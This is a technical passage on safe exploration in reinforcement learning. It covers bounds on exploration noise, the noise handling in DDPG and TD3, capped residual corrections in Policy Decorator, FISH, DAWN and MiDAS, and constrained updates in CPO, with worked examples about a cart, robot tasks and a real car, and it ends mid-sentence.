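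A limit on actions is useful only if it also keeps the state within bounds. To see when it does, compare a run with noise to a run of the same actor without noise from the same starting state, and let *d* be the distance between the two states. Suppose that the machine and the actor together multiply this distance by at most *L* per step, and that an action error of size ε adds at most *K*ε. Then

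$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + K\varepsilon$$

The two runs start together, so *d* is at most *K*ε after one step and *K*ε(1 + *L*) after two. After *k* steps,

$$d_k \le K\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1}) = K\varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

For example, if *K* = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and *L* = 1.05, the deviation can reach 0.33 after 20 steps and 1.2 after 40. If *L* is 0.9 instead, the deviation never exceeds 0.1. The same noise limit may therefore protect one machine indefinitely and another for only a second or two, depending on whether the actor corrects deviations. In the cart example, the centring controller did this and the near-zero actor did not.

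This bound describes the worst case, in which the noise stays at its maximum in one direction. Independent noise rarely comes near it, but correlated noise can. In the next illustration, the state is a single number, with *L* = 0.9 and *K* = 0.1 as before. The noise stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.058, the same as a uniform distribution over that range.

| Share of each noise value carried over to the next step | Typical deviation of the state (standard deviation) | Largest possible deviation |
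|---|---|---|
| none | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| 85% | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| 99.85% | 0.057 | 0.1 |

With independent noise, the largest possible deviation is more than seven standard deviations, so a designer who needs only a high probability of safety could allow larger noise. With noise that changes very slowly, it is less than two standard deviations, and the worst-case bound is close to the deviations that will occur.

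The main difficulty is finding *L*. It has to hold in every state the machine might reach, and there is no direct way to determine it for a neural-network actor on an imperfectly known machine. It can also change abruptly when a motor reaches its limit. A cart that is already braking at full force cannot brake harder to correct a deviation, so an actor with *L* = 0.9 in the middle of the track may have *L* above 1 near a wall.

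The bound also assumes that the noise-free run is safe. The noise limit is relative to the current actor's action, and updates change that action. In the earlier example, the critic's wrong slope weakened the braking force by 0.02 with every update. Suppose the noise is clipped to 0.05. Before any updates, noise that stays at this limit reduces the braking force from 0.9 to 0.85, and the cart stops in time. After three updates, the actor brakes with 0.84, the same noise reduces this to 0.79, and the cart hits the wall from the same state. Updates can also raise *L*, and then the state bound calculated for the starting policy no longer applies.

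### Noise that the critic leaves out

DDPG has a further weakness near limits, even if the critic fits its targets perfectly. The executed action contains noise, but the critic's target *y* = *r* + γ*Q′*(*s′*, μ′(*s′*)) uses the next action without noise. The critic therefore estimates the return assuming no noise from the next step onwards.

Suppose a vehicle has to pass an obstacle. The return is 10 minus the planned clearance if it gets past, and −100 if it collides. Noise shifts its path by up to 0.1 towards or away from the obstacle, with all shifts equally likely. A path that only just clears the obstacle returns 10 without noise, but with noise the vehicle collides half the time and the average return is −45. A path with a clearance of 0.1 returns 9.9 with or without noise. DDPG's target is higher for the first path, at 10 compared with 9.9.

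Collisions enter the replay buffer, and the critic learns low values for the noisy actions that caused them. These low values don't propagate to earlier states, because the targets for those states use the value of the noise-free action, so more data would not correct their estimates. A neural network may lower the value of the noise-free action somewhat, since it tends to assign similar values to similar actions, but the targets don't ensure this.

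If the noise will be switched off after training, DDPG's estimate is right for the final policy but too high for the policies that run during training. On-policy evaluation avoids this mismatch because it learns from the consequences of the actions the policy takes, including the noise. This training favors actions that keep a distance from a limit, as long as the reward or cost registers the violation.

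TD3 partly closes this gap within an off-policy method. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, add noise to the next action in the target:

$$y = r+\gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s',\mu'(s')+\epsilon\big),\qquad \epsilon = \text{clip}\big(\mathcal N(0,0.2),\,-0.5,\,0.5\big)$$

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" adds clipped noise to the target action, mainly to stop the actor from exploiting narrow peaks in the critic's estimates. The paper also argues that policies learned from this kind of target "tend to be safer", because they favour actions that still work when slightly disturbed. For example, if a narrow path runs beside an obstacle, a target with the right amount of noise would average over the collisions and give a wider path a higher value.

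The TD3 paper's experiments measured returns in evaluations without exploration noise, so they do not test the claim about safety. Removing target policy smoothing from TD3 lowered the average return in all four tasks of the ablation study, from 3,305 to 2,393 in Hopper but only from 4,185 to 4,155 in Ant. Adding only the smoothing to the paper's retuned version of DDPG raised the average return in three tasks and lowered it in Hopper.

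TD3 clips the noise it adds to the action in its target calculation, but that action is never executed, so the clipping does not limit exploration. To explore, Fujimoto and colleagues added unclipped Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the executed actions. They also began each run with 1,000 or 10,000 steps of purely exploratory actions, to make the results less dependent on the initial actor. A designer who has a safe starting policy must remove this phase, because it would defeat the policy's purpose.

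TD3's target noise is twice as large as its exploration noise, which is cautious, but the algorithm draws the target noise independently for each target. If the machine explores with slow Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, the critic will still underestimate the danger of many pushes in the same direction. Fujimoto and colleagues found no performance benefit from Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise and did not use it.

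### When safe noise biases the gradient

Close to a limit, the safe actions may all lie on one side of the action the actor chose. Noise restricted to these safe actions has a nonzero mean and a smaller spread than elsewhere. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) showed that both changes can distort the gradient that trains a deterministic actor.

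A small calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that the actor's action lies exactly on the limit, and let *e* be the executed action minus the actor's action, so that only negative values of *e* are safe. The advantage of an action is its return minus the return of the actor's own action, and here it is

$$A(e) = -0.1e-2e^2$$

The true slope at *e* = 0 is −0.1 and the best action is at *e* = −0.025, so the actor should move its action slightly inside the limit.

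The learner explores with *e* uniform between −0.2 and 0, and fits a straight line through zero to the advantages it observes. The least-squares slope is

$$\frac{E[eA]}{E[e^2]} = -0.1-2\,\frac{E[e^3]}{E[e^2]} = -0.1+0.3 = +0.2$$

Most samples lie well inside the limit, where the return is lower than at the limit. The fitted line therefore rises towards the limit, and the update pushes the actor into it. With symmetric noise between −0.2 and 0.2, *E*[*e*³] would be zero and the slope would be correct.

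This error causes no violations while the restriction is in place, because the machine still executes only safe actions. But the actor learns to push its actions toward the limit, and it would be dangerous if someone later removed the restriction.

In Gros and Zanon's method, the actor is a robust model predictive controller instead of a neural network. At each step, the controller uses a model to search for the multi-step plan that minimizes its cost function while satisfying the constraints under every disturbance within an assumed range. It executes the first action of the plan and then plans again. Learning adjusts parameters θ, which can affect the controller's cost function, model and constraints.

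The method explores by adding a random linear term to the planner's objective and solving the planning problem again under the same constraints. The resulting action varies randomly but always satisfies the constraints. Action projection, by contrast, adds noise to the action first and then corrects it.

Their critic estimates the advantage with a function that is linear in *e*:

$$\hat A = w^\top \nabla_\theta\pi\; M\,(e-c)$$

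Here *w* contains the weights that the critic learns. The usual theory sets *M* to the identity matrix and *c* to zero. Let σ scale the variance of the random term, and let ηₑ and Σₑ be the mean and covariance of the resulting exploration in a given state. Along with more ordinary assumptions about smoothness and stability, Gros and Zanon require

$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\eta_e-c}{\sigma}=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{M\,\Sigma_e}{\sigma}=I$$

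The estimated gradient provably approaches the true one as the noise shrinks to zero if *c* matches the average of the noise and *M* corrects for its uneven spread. Correcting for the spread matters because all states share the same weights *w*. Without *M*, the fit would depend mostly on states with wide exploration and give little weight to those close to a limit.

The two corrections come from the planner itself. If *g*(*d*) is the action that the planner chooses when the random term is *d*, and *d* has covariance σΣ, then

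$$c=\frac{\sigma}{2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial d_i\,\partial d_j}\,\Sigma_{ij}, \qquad M=\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial d}\,\Sigma\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial d}^{\!\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

with all derivatives taken at *d* = 0. (Their stated formula for *c* omits the factor σ, but their proof requires it.) Near an active constraint, the action hardly responds to *d* in the blocked direction. The first derivatives there are small, so *M* is large. These derivatives would not exist at a sharp edge, so Gros and Zanon use an interior-point solver, which replaces the edge with a smooth barrier just inside it. A parameter τ sets how soft the barrier is.

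The learner doesn't observe the advantage directly, so it has to subtract an estimate of the actor's own return, called the baseline. This estimate is never exact. The table shows the effect and limits of subtracting the average in the one-sided example. It gives the fitted slopes for two noise ranges, with an exact baseline and with one that is 0.01 too high. The true slope is −0.10.

| Noise range | Line through zero, perfect baseline | Line through zero, baseline 0.01 too high | Average noise subtracted, either baseline |
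|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
| −0.02 to 0 | −0.07 | +0.68 | −0.06 |

With the wide range, subtracting the average noise makes the slope estimate slightly worse, because the fit then gives the slope in the middle of the range instead of at the limit. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it only describes what happens as the noise shrinks. With the narrow range, curvature hardly matters, but a tiny baseline error reverses the direction of the update unless the average is subtracted, which removes the effect completely. A designer who restricts noise to one side of a limit therefore needs both small noise and a correction for its average.

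Gros and Zanon tested the method in simulation on a point in a plane that had to stay within a distance of 1 of the origin. The planner looked 10 steps ahead with a slightly wrong model and allowed for disturbances of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. Each learning update used 30 runs of 20 steps. They tested one case where the real system was stable and one where it was unstable. In both, the objective being minimized fell over training, and the trajectories moved closer to the target without leaving the permitted region.

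They restricted the parameter updates as well as the noise. After each update, the planner's model and disturbance range had to remain consistent with the transitions recorded so far. They acknowledge that with a finite amount of data, this makes safety probable but not certain.

The experiment shows that the complete method can work on a small problem. It provides no evidence that the gradient corrections are necessary, because Gros and Zanon did not run a version without them. They write that the error from omitting the corrections "is yet to be investigated in detail". The corrections also don't carry over directly to DDPG, whose critic is a neural network and can represent a curved advantage. That critic still has to infer the slope at the edge from data on one side, and the cart's braking example showed how badly a critic can extrapolate.

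Corrections also cannot always recover the right gradient. As the barrier becomes a hard edge (τ → 0), the planner stops exploring across an active constraint. The estimated gradient is still correct if learning changes only the planner's cost function. If learning can also change the model or the constraints, the gradient can be wrong for parameters that would move the action across the edge, because the learner has no data in that direction. Gros and Zanon therefore recommend keeping τ above zero in such cases.

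### The cost of exploring less

Small noise reduces the danger at each step, but the learner then needs more steps. If returns vary randomly with standard deviation *s*, and the noise has standard deviation *q*, then the standard error of a slope fitted to *n* independent samples is about

$$\frac{s}{q\sqrt n}$$

If a designer cuts the noise to a quarter of its amplitude, the learner needs about 16 times as many samples to estimate the gradient with the same precision. A smaller change in the action produces a smaller change in the return, which is harder to distinguish from chance. DDPG has the same difficulty, though the factor will differ for it because it reuses old data and fits many states together.

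With unbounded noise, the extra steps that smaller noise requires can cause more violations than the smaller noise prevents. Suppose an action is unsafe when Gaussian noise exceeds 0.05 in one direction. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens in 31% of steps, or about 309 times in 1,000 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.025, it happens in only 2.3% of steps, but the learner needs 16,000 steps, which produce about 364 violations. If the margin is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the smaller noise is safer, with about 0.5 violations compared with 159 for the larger noise. A hard bound inside the margin avoids this problem because extra steps then add only time and wear.

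Measurements suggest that limiting noise often harms learning less than the formula implies. Hollenstein and colleagues trained DDPG, TD3 and two versions of SAC on six simulated tasks with noise scales from 0.1 to 1.7. Larger noise usually led the agent to visit more of the state space, but in most tasks, agents that visited more of it performed worse. The scale of the noise mattered more than its type or schedule, and the Walker2D robot needed very small noise. They did not count violations or test scales below 0.1, so their results support modest noise in many tasks but provide little evidence about very tight limits.

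In Mountain-Car, one of the six tasks, a limit on exploration noise can prevent learning altogether. The car is in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. Using force costs reward, which makes standing still a local optimum. When noise alone drove the car, Gaussian noise of scale 0.6 and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise of scale 0.5 earned almost the same return (−30.2 and −30.4), but learning succeeded only with the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. The 16-fold rule concerns how precisely the local slope is estimated, but samples from near the bottom of the valley will not include the reward at the top, however many are taken. A safe starting policy that already reaches the top would remove this problem, since the learner would only have to improve on it.

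### Noise on a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used DDPG to teach a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The actor received a camera image, the speed and the steering angle. It controlled the steering directly and set a target speed for a conventional controller to reach. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The networks started from random weights, so the experiment had no safe starting policy.

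Kendall and colleagues did not limit the noise tightly. In simulation, they used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. If each noise value follows from the last as in their formula, the standard deviation settles at about 0.44 before any decay, on a steering range from −1 to 1. This is slightly more than the 0.38 of the original DDPG settings, but each value retains only 40% of the previous one, so the pushes are much briefer. For the real car, they adjusted the noise until the vehicle behaved much as it had in the simulator, so the simulator's values do not necessarily suit a real car.

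"Learning to Drive in a Day" describes the choice of noise as a trade-off between exploration and the safety driver's comfort. Noise with a larger variance explores more, while smaller noise that returns quickly to zero is easier for the driver to anticipate. Predictable noise also improves safety, because the driver has to recognise when the car is no longer under control. None of the formulas above includes this benefit. The noise was set to halve every 250 episodes, but the longest reported training run lasted 35, by which time it would have fallen by only 9%.

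The table gives each method's best result. One version learned directly from camera images, and the other from a compressed version of them. "Driving straight" means driving at a constant speed without steering.

| Method | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Driver takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 | 7.35 |
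| Driving straight | – | – | 11 | 22.7 |
| DDPG, camera images | 35 | 298.8 m | 1 | 143.2 |
| DDPG, compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 0 | – |

The best final policy drove the whole route without help, but the car clearly needed frequent takeovers during training. With camera images, it covered an average of 8.5 metres per training episode, hardly more than the distance between takeovers under random actions in the test. With compressed images, the average was about 18 metres. An episode could also end because the car was going too fast, so these figures don't give the exact number of takeovers.

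The driver provided the main protection. The driver took over when the car left the lane and could not recover, and could regain control by touching the brake, throttle or steering wheel, switching off the automation or pressing the emergency stop. In the bound on state deviations, the driver limited *k*, the number of steps over which an error could grow, and the speed cut-off limited how far the car could travel in that time. Both protections worked whatever the actor had learned, so a randomly initialised network with large steering noise could train on a real road. They also depended on an attentive driver, a low speed and a private road.

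## Keeping the learned policy close to the starting policy: bounded corrections

A noise limit keeps the executed action close to the current actor's action, but every update can change that actor. A designer with a trusted base policy can instead cap the whole difference between the executed action and the base policy's action. Residual learning makes this easy, because the actor's output is already a correction to a frozen base policy. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) combines such a cap with a schedule that introduces the correction gradually.

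### The cap and the schedule

Their learner is SAC. For each component of the action, the algorithm draws a number *u* from the actor's Gaussian distribution, squashes it into the range from −1 to 1 with a tanh function, and multiplies it by a small factor α:

$$a=\pi_{\text{base}}(s)+\alpha\tanh(u),\qquad u\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(s),\,\sigma_\theta(s)^2\big)$$

Each component of the executed action stays within α of the corresponding component of the base action, regardless of what the network has learned or what value the algorithm samples. With *n* components, the Euclidean distance between the two actions can reach α√*n*.

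The cap covers both the actor's drift and the noise because the algorithm draws the noise before it scales the result. DDPG normally adds noise to the actor's final action, which could push the action past the cap. With α = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added after scaling, the executed action would be more than 0.1 from the base action in 62% of steps even if the correction were zero. To keep the cap, a designer using DDPG would add the noise to the network's output, clip the sum to the range from −1 to 1, and then multiply by α.

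The schedule determines how often the machine uses the correction at all. At step *t* it executes

$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{base}}(s)+\alpha\tanh(u) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_t\\ \pi_{\text{base}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \varepsilon_t=\min(t/H,\,1)$$

With *H* = 100,000, the first 1,000 steps contain about 5 corrected actions and the first 10,000 contain about 500. Early corrections are therefore far apart, so the base policy can usually recover before the next one. However, the schedule does not make the corrections smaller, and after step *H* every action includes one.

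### When a cap keeps the cart safe

The cart in the earlier example is 0.4 from the wall and moving towards it at speed 0.8, so it has to brake with a force of at least 0.8 to stop in time. The table is for a base policy that brakes with the same force until the cart stops.

| Base braking force | Cap α | Possible braking force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.95 | always stops in time |
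| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1 | may hit the wall |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | always hits the wall |

In the first row, the cap is smaller than the 0.1 margin between the base action and the limit. The misleading critic that made an unrestrained actor crash after six updates could not reduce the braking force below 0.85 after any number of updates. In the second row, the cap is larger than the margin and no longer protects the cart. In the third, the base policy is unsafe, and the cap prevents the learner from fixing it.

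A cap can also rule out the best action even when it is safe. Suppose the cart is at rest 0.5 from the centre, and a cautious base policy pushes it towards the centre with a force of 0.1. At full force, the cart would cover the first half of the distance in 0.7 time units and still have room to brake. With a cap of 0.1, the strongest push is 0.2, and the first half takes 1.6 time units. A cap large enough to allow full force here would be too loose to keep the cart safe near the wall.

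A designer could let the cap vary with the state, but this requires knowing the base policy's margin in every state. Yuan and colleagues found that only a few critical states needed adjustment, and they suggest that future work identify these more precisely to save computation. The same information would also help a designer decide where to relax the cap.

Because the base policy never changes, the earlier bound on how far noise can move the machine's state applies throughout training, with α as the size of the action error. The bound's worst case is more realistic here than with random noise, because a learned correction can push in the same direction at every step.

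### Tests of Policy Decorator

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. Four came from the ManiSkill benchmark: stacking a cube, inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance, turning unfamiliar taps, and pushing unfamiliar chairs. In the other four, from the Adroit benchmark, a robot hand opened a door, turned a pen, hammered a nail and moved a ball. The learner received a reward only for success.

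One of the base policies was Behavior Transformer, a network that imitates demonstrations and can represent several ways of doing a task. It learned from 1,000 demonstrations for each ManiSkill task and 25 for each Adroit task.

| Task | Success of base policy | Cap α | Schedule length *H* (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 71% | 0.03 | 1,000,000 |
| Peg | 15% | 0.3 | 8,000,000 |
| Tap | 41% | 0.2 | 500,000 |
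| Chair | 18% | 0.2 | 4,000,000 |
| Door | 78% | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Pen | 65% | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Hammer | 23% | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Ball | 20% | 0.2 | 100,000 |

With the learned correction, the average success rate over ten seeds was nearly perfect in all eight tasks. The results were similar with Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. That comparison covered only six tasks, because Diffusion Policy already succeeded more than 99% of the time in the other two.

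Residual learning without the cap or the schedule improved on Diffusion Policy in three of the six tasks and did poorly with Behavior Transformer. Early in training, random corrections pushed the robot so far off course that it rarely received a reward. Later, the corrections often grew larger than the base actions and destroyed the base policy's behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues tested every combination of the parts on the cube and chair tasks. Residual learning alone did not improve the base policy enough, the cap was essential, and the schedule made learning faster. Final success rates were similar for caps from 0.03 to 0.1 on the cube task and from 0.1 to 0.5 on the chair task, though the speed of learning varied. A cap that was too small could lower final performance, and one that was too large slowed learning. If the schedule was too short, learning could fail completely.

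These caps helped the robots learn, but they are a poor measure of safety. Yuan and colleagues usually started with a cap close to the typical size of the demonstrated actions and then adjusted it. A correction of that size can cancel a typical base action. For the peg task, they used a cap of 0.3 with Behavior Transformer and 0.1 with Diffusion Policy, although the force that would damage the peg or the box does not depend on which network controls the arm.

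### Correcting only some components of the action

Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Robot to FISH*, restricted which components of the action the learner could correct, rather than how large the corrections could be. Their method, FISH (Fast Imitation of Skills from Humans), uses a version of DDPG to learn corrections for chosen components and leaves the rest to the base policy alone.

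Restricting corrections to some action components can be safer than capping their size if the designer knows which components matter for the constraint. Suppose the action sets a ball's velocity near a straight wall. If the learner can correct only the movement parallel to the wall, even a large correction cannot push the ball into it, because the base policy alone controls the distance to the wall. On a robot arm, a single component may affect several constraints. In one FISH task, where an arm flipped a bagel with a spatula, the learner corrected only movements along the Z axis. If that axis is vertical, the restriction prevents unexpected sideways movements but doesn't stop the arm from pressing the spatula too hard into the pan.

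FISH learned nine tasks on three real robots from at most a minute of demonstrations and 20 minutes of practice per task. Its average success rate was 93%, compared with 24% for ROT, the *Watch and Match* method that fine-tunes the whole cloned policy. In the bagel task, FISH learned faster when it corrected only the Z axis than when it corrected all three axes and the rotation.

The restriction did not prevent an early drop in performance. The base policy could sometimes flip a bagel, but the untrained corrections reduced its success rate to zero before learning improved it. Haldar and colleagues tried penalising corrections whenever the critic gave the base policy a higher value. This kept the corrections too small to be useful. Final success was 40% with the penalty and 90% without it for flipping the bagel, and 40% and 80% for picking up a dollar bill with a robot hand.

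They also argue that restricting exploration makes it safer, and show photographs of a four-fingered robot hand whose fingers collided and bent into unnatural poses while exploring along all its action dimensions. But the hand was training with ROT, so the photographs don't show whether exploring every dimension or fine-tuning the whole policy caused the collisions. They report no collision counts for either method.

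### Teaching the critic about the base policy

A cap limits the damage a poor critic can do, but the learner still needs a good critic to improve. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the cap from Policy Decorator, removed the schedule, and examined what limited the critic. They ran the experiments on the peg, tap and chair tasks with Diffusion Policy and eight seeds.

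First, the base policy ran alone before training and stored up to 40,000 transitions in the replay buffer. Without this data, the peg task failed entirely and the other two took much longer to learn. More data consistently helped, and the final setup used 20,000 transitions.

They call the data a "value anchor" because the critic learns from it what returns the base policy actually achieves. To test this explanation, they compared the critic's estimates for base actions with the measured returns. The error fell quickly and stayed low when the data was included, but without it the error shrank briefly and then grew rapidly.

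Adding exploration to this phase did not help. Performance on the peg task collapsed with Gaussian noise of scale 0.1, and the task also failed when the robot kept the same random offset throughout each episode. Running the base policy alone did at least as well as every alternative. This helps with safety because the phase then needs none of the random actions that Xiao and colleagues used in their warm-up.

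Ma and colleagues then tried a separate warm-up in which they trained the critic on this data while the correction stayed frozen. None of the versions they tested improved learning, and several slowed it. The cause lies in SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for keeping its actions random. With κ as the weight of the bonus, the critic's target is

$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q'_i(s',a')-\kappa\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big)$$

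At the start, the correction is close to zero and has almost no spread, so its probability density is very high. Suppose the correction has 28 components, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. The average value of log π is then about 154. Even with κ = 0.01, the entropy term lowers the target by about 1.5 at every step. The reward in these tasks is only −1 or 0, so the critic mostly learns about the correction's lack of randomness instead of the task.

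SAC normally adjusts κ automatically, which makes the problem worse. It raises κ until the actor becomes more random, but a frozen actor cannot change, so κ keeps growing. When Ma and colleagues fixed κ at 0.01, the critic's estimates still collapsed far below the true returns, and four times as much data did not help. Removing the entropy term prevented the collapse, but the targets changed when normal training began. Yuan and colleagues had also seen κ grow out of control when they tried a critic warm-up while fine-tuning Behavior Transformer with SAC. Fixing κ during the warm-up still left three of six runs unstable once they let SAC adjust κ again.

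These results show that a designer cannot simply copy the burn-in from *Residual Policy Learning* into SAC. They are not evidence against the burn-in in that paper, which uses DDPG, an algorithm with no entropy bonus.

The second difficulty is that the cap makes the correction hard for the critic to detect, because the critic receives only the sum of the correction, which is at most 0.1, and a much larger base action. Ma and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a standard range. This roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction. Without layer normalisation, the peg task failed almost completely at every cap from 0.05 to 0.4.

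The DAWN method combines the 20,000 base-policy transitions with layer normalisation. It reached 90% success on the peg task about six times faster than Policy Decorator.

### Does gradual introduction hide a bad critic?

Ma and colleagues argue that Policy Decorator's schedule masks the symptoms of poor critic learning. They add that the schedule may do harm once the critic learns well, because its changing probability keeps shifting the distribution of the learner's data, and because much of that data comes from the base policy alone, while the critic has to estimate values for the corrected policy.

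The first claim has some support. The schedule improved Policy Decorator, particularly on the peg task, but DAWN, which used no schedule, learned faster. The claim of harm is untested because DAWN was not run with a schedule.

The two methods are more similar than this comparison suggests, because both give the critic a substantial amount of base-policy data. With *H* = 30,000, the setting for the peg task with Diffusion Policy, the schedule makes the robot use the base policy alone for about 15,000 of the first 30,000 steps. DAWN uses the base policy alone for 20,000 steps, all before the correction starts to learn.

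A schedule could make exploration safer, even if it slows learning, because it reduces the number of corrected actions while the correction is still largely random. DAWN switches abruptly from using the base policy alone to adding a correction at every step. The correction starts near zero, so the switch changes the actions little at first, but the first bad updates affect every action.

### When the better action is outside the cap

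A cap works well only if good actions are close to the base actions. This is doubtful for the base policies that Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) studied in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, because those policies had learned the task from a single demonstration. The researchers started with π0.5, a large pretrained model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, fine-tuned it on the demonstration, and then froze it.

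Their method, MiDAS, trains a small actor that receives the base policy's proposed action and outputs the action to execute:

$$a=\tanh(u),\qquad u\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(s,a_{\text{base}}),\,\sigma_\theta(s,a_{\text{base}})^2\big)$$

This formula has no α and doesn't add the base action, so the actor can replace the proposal completely. Before online learning, the actor learns to copy the proposals, and the critic trains on the demonstration and a few attempts by the base policy. During online learning, the algorithm samples several actions, adjusts them to raise the critic's value estimates, and trains the actor to reproduce the adjusted actions. It also gives successful attempts extra weight in the critic's training, because some base policies succeed only 2–5% of the time.

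The table gives average success rates over three seeds on two simulated benchmarks. Steering changes the random input from which the base policy generates actions. Self-imitation trains on the robot's own successful attempts. DICE-RL learns corrections to the frozen policy's actions and selectively penalises departures from that policy's behaviour.

| Benchmark | One demonstration only | Steering | Self-imitation | DICE-RL | MiDAS |
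|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (10 tasks) | 33.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| RoboCasa (3 tasks) | 22.2% | 19.1% | 34.0% | 69.3% | 89.3% |

The RoboCasa averages leave out a fourth task, in which every method scored zero.

Kowshik and colleagues then drew 33 actions from each method at one critical state. The closest MiDAS action was 4.54 from the nearest base-policy sample, compared with 0.02 for steering and 0.11 for self-imitation. Only MiDAS succeeded from this state. They conclude that the successful action lay outside the range that the base policy effectively produces.

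An action here is a sequence of movements, so the distance between two actions adds up over many numbers. If each number runs from −1 to 1, a distance of 4.54 is possible under a cap of 0.1 only if the sequence has more than 2,000 numbers. Under a cap of 0.3, it would need about 230. A tight cap could therefore easily have excluded the successful action.

This is good evidence that a fixed neighbourhood can be too small, but it comes from one state, and another successful action may have been closer. The main comparisons also don't include a capped correction such as Policy Decorator's. DICE-RL did almost as well on LIBERO-Long while penalising some departures from the base policy. Policy Decorator raised the success rate on the peg task from 15% to nearly 100% with a cap of 0.3, so a low initial success rate doesn't by itself mean that the learner needs large corrections.

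MiDAS also raised success rates on a real two-armed robot, from 40% to 67% at sorting blocks and from 27% to 80% at placing a knife and a donut on a plate, with five to six hours of practice. The base policy for the plate task fails 73% of the time, so staying close to it does little to ensure good performance, but it may still move the arms gently. The formula does nothing to keep the movements gentle once the actor can replace the base policy's actions.

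These studies do not show whether capped corrections cause fewer accidents. Yuan and colleagues, Haldar and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues did not count constraint violations, and the main results of Kowshik and colleagues are success rates. The safety argument for a cap therefore depends on calculations like the one for the cart, which require a designer to know how far the base action is from the limit.

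## Safe starts with constrained updates: Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

A designer who doesn't know how far the base action is from the limit can instead measure cost during training and restrict each update so that the next policy's predicted cost stays within a safety budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, a method of this kind for neural networks.

CPO is on-policy and explores by sampling actions from its actor's output distribution, so the costs it measures include accidents caused by exploration.

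### One CPO update

At iteration *k*, the algorithm runs the current policy π_k for a large batch of steps and estimates two advantages for each action. *A*(*s*, *a*) is the extra reward that follows if the policy takes action *a* now instead of its average action and then continues as usual. *A_C*(*s*, *a*) is the extra cost. The next policy is the solution to

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

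Here *J_C* is a policy's expected discounted cost, *d* is the safety budget, and ρ_k is the distribution of states the current policy visits. The last condition limits the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the actor outputs a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, moving its mean by *m* produces a divergence of *m*²/(2σ²). With δ = 0.01, the mean can move by about 0.14σ if it moves equally far in every state.

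Solving this problem exactly takes too much computation for a neural network. CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, solves that simpler problem, and then shrinks the resulting step until the batch's estimates satisfy both constraints.

If no step within the divergence limit can bring the predicted cost under the budget, CPO ignores reward for one update and takes a recovery step:

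$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

The vector *b* is the gradient of the cost, and the matrix *H* describes how quickly the divergence grows as the weights change. The square root makes the step as long as the divergence limit allows, though CPO may then shorten it in the same way as an ordinary step.

Suppose the cart's policy has a single weight, its average braking force, with σ = 0.1. One update can change this force by at most 0.014. Weaker braking earns more reward, but each reduction of 0.01 raises the expected cost by 0.2, and the cost budget is 1.

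| Expected cost now | What the budget requires | CPO's update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | braking weaker by at most 0.005 | weakens braking by 0.005 |
| 1.2 | braking stronger by at least 0.01 | strengthens braking by 0.01 |
| 2.0 | braking stronger by at least 0.05, which is out of reach | recovery step, strengthens braking by 0.014 |

In the last row, each recovery step lowers the cost by about 0.28, so the cart needs three recovery steps and one ordinary update to return to the budget. CPO must run each of these policies for a full batch before updating it. The batches in *Constrained Policy Optimization* contained 50,000 or 100,000 steps, so the cart would be over budget for at least 200,000 steps. A feasible starting policy avoids this at the beginning of training, but not after a bad update.

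### How much cost the bound allows

CPO comes with a worst-case bound on the next policy's cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon=\max_s\Big|\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|$$

So ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, measured against the old policy.

The second term exists because CPO predicts the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. The new policy visits somewhat different ones. The proof shows that this difference adds at most

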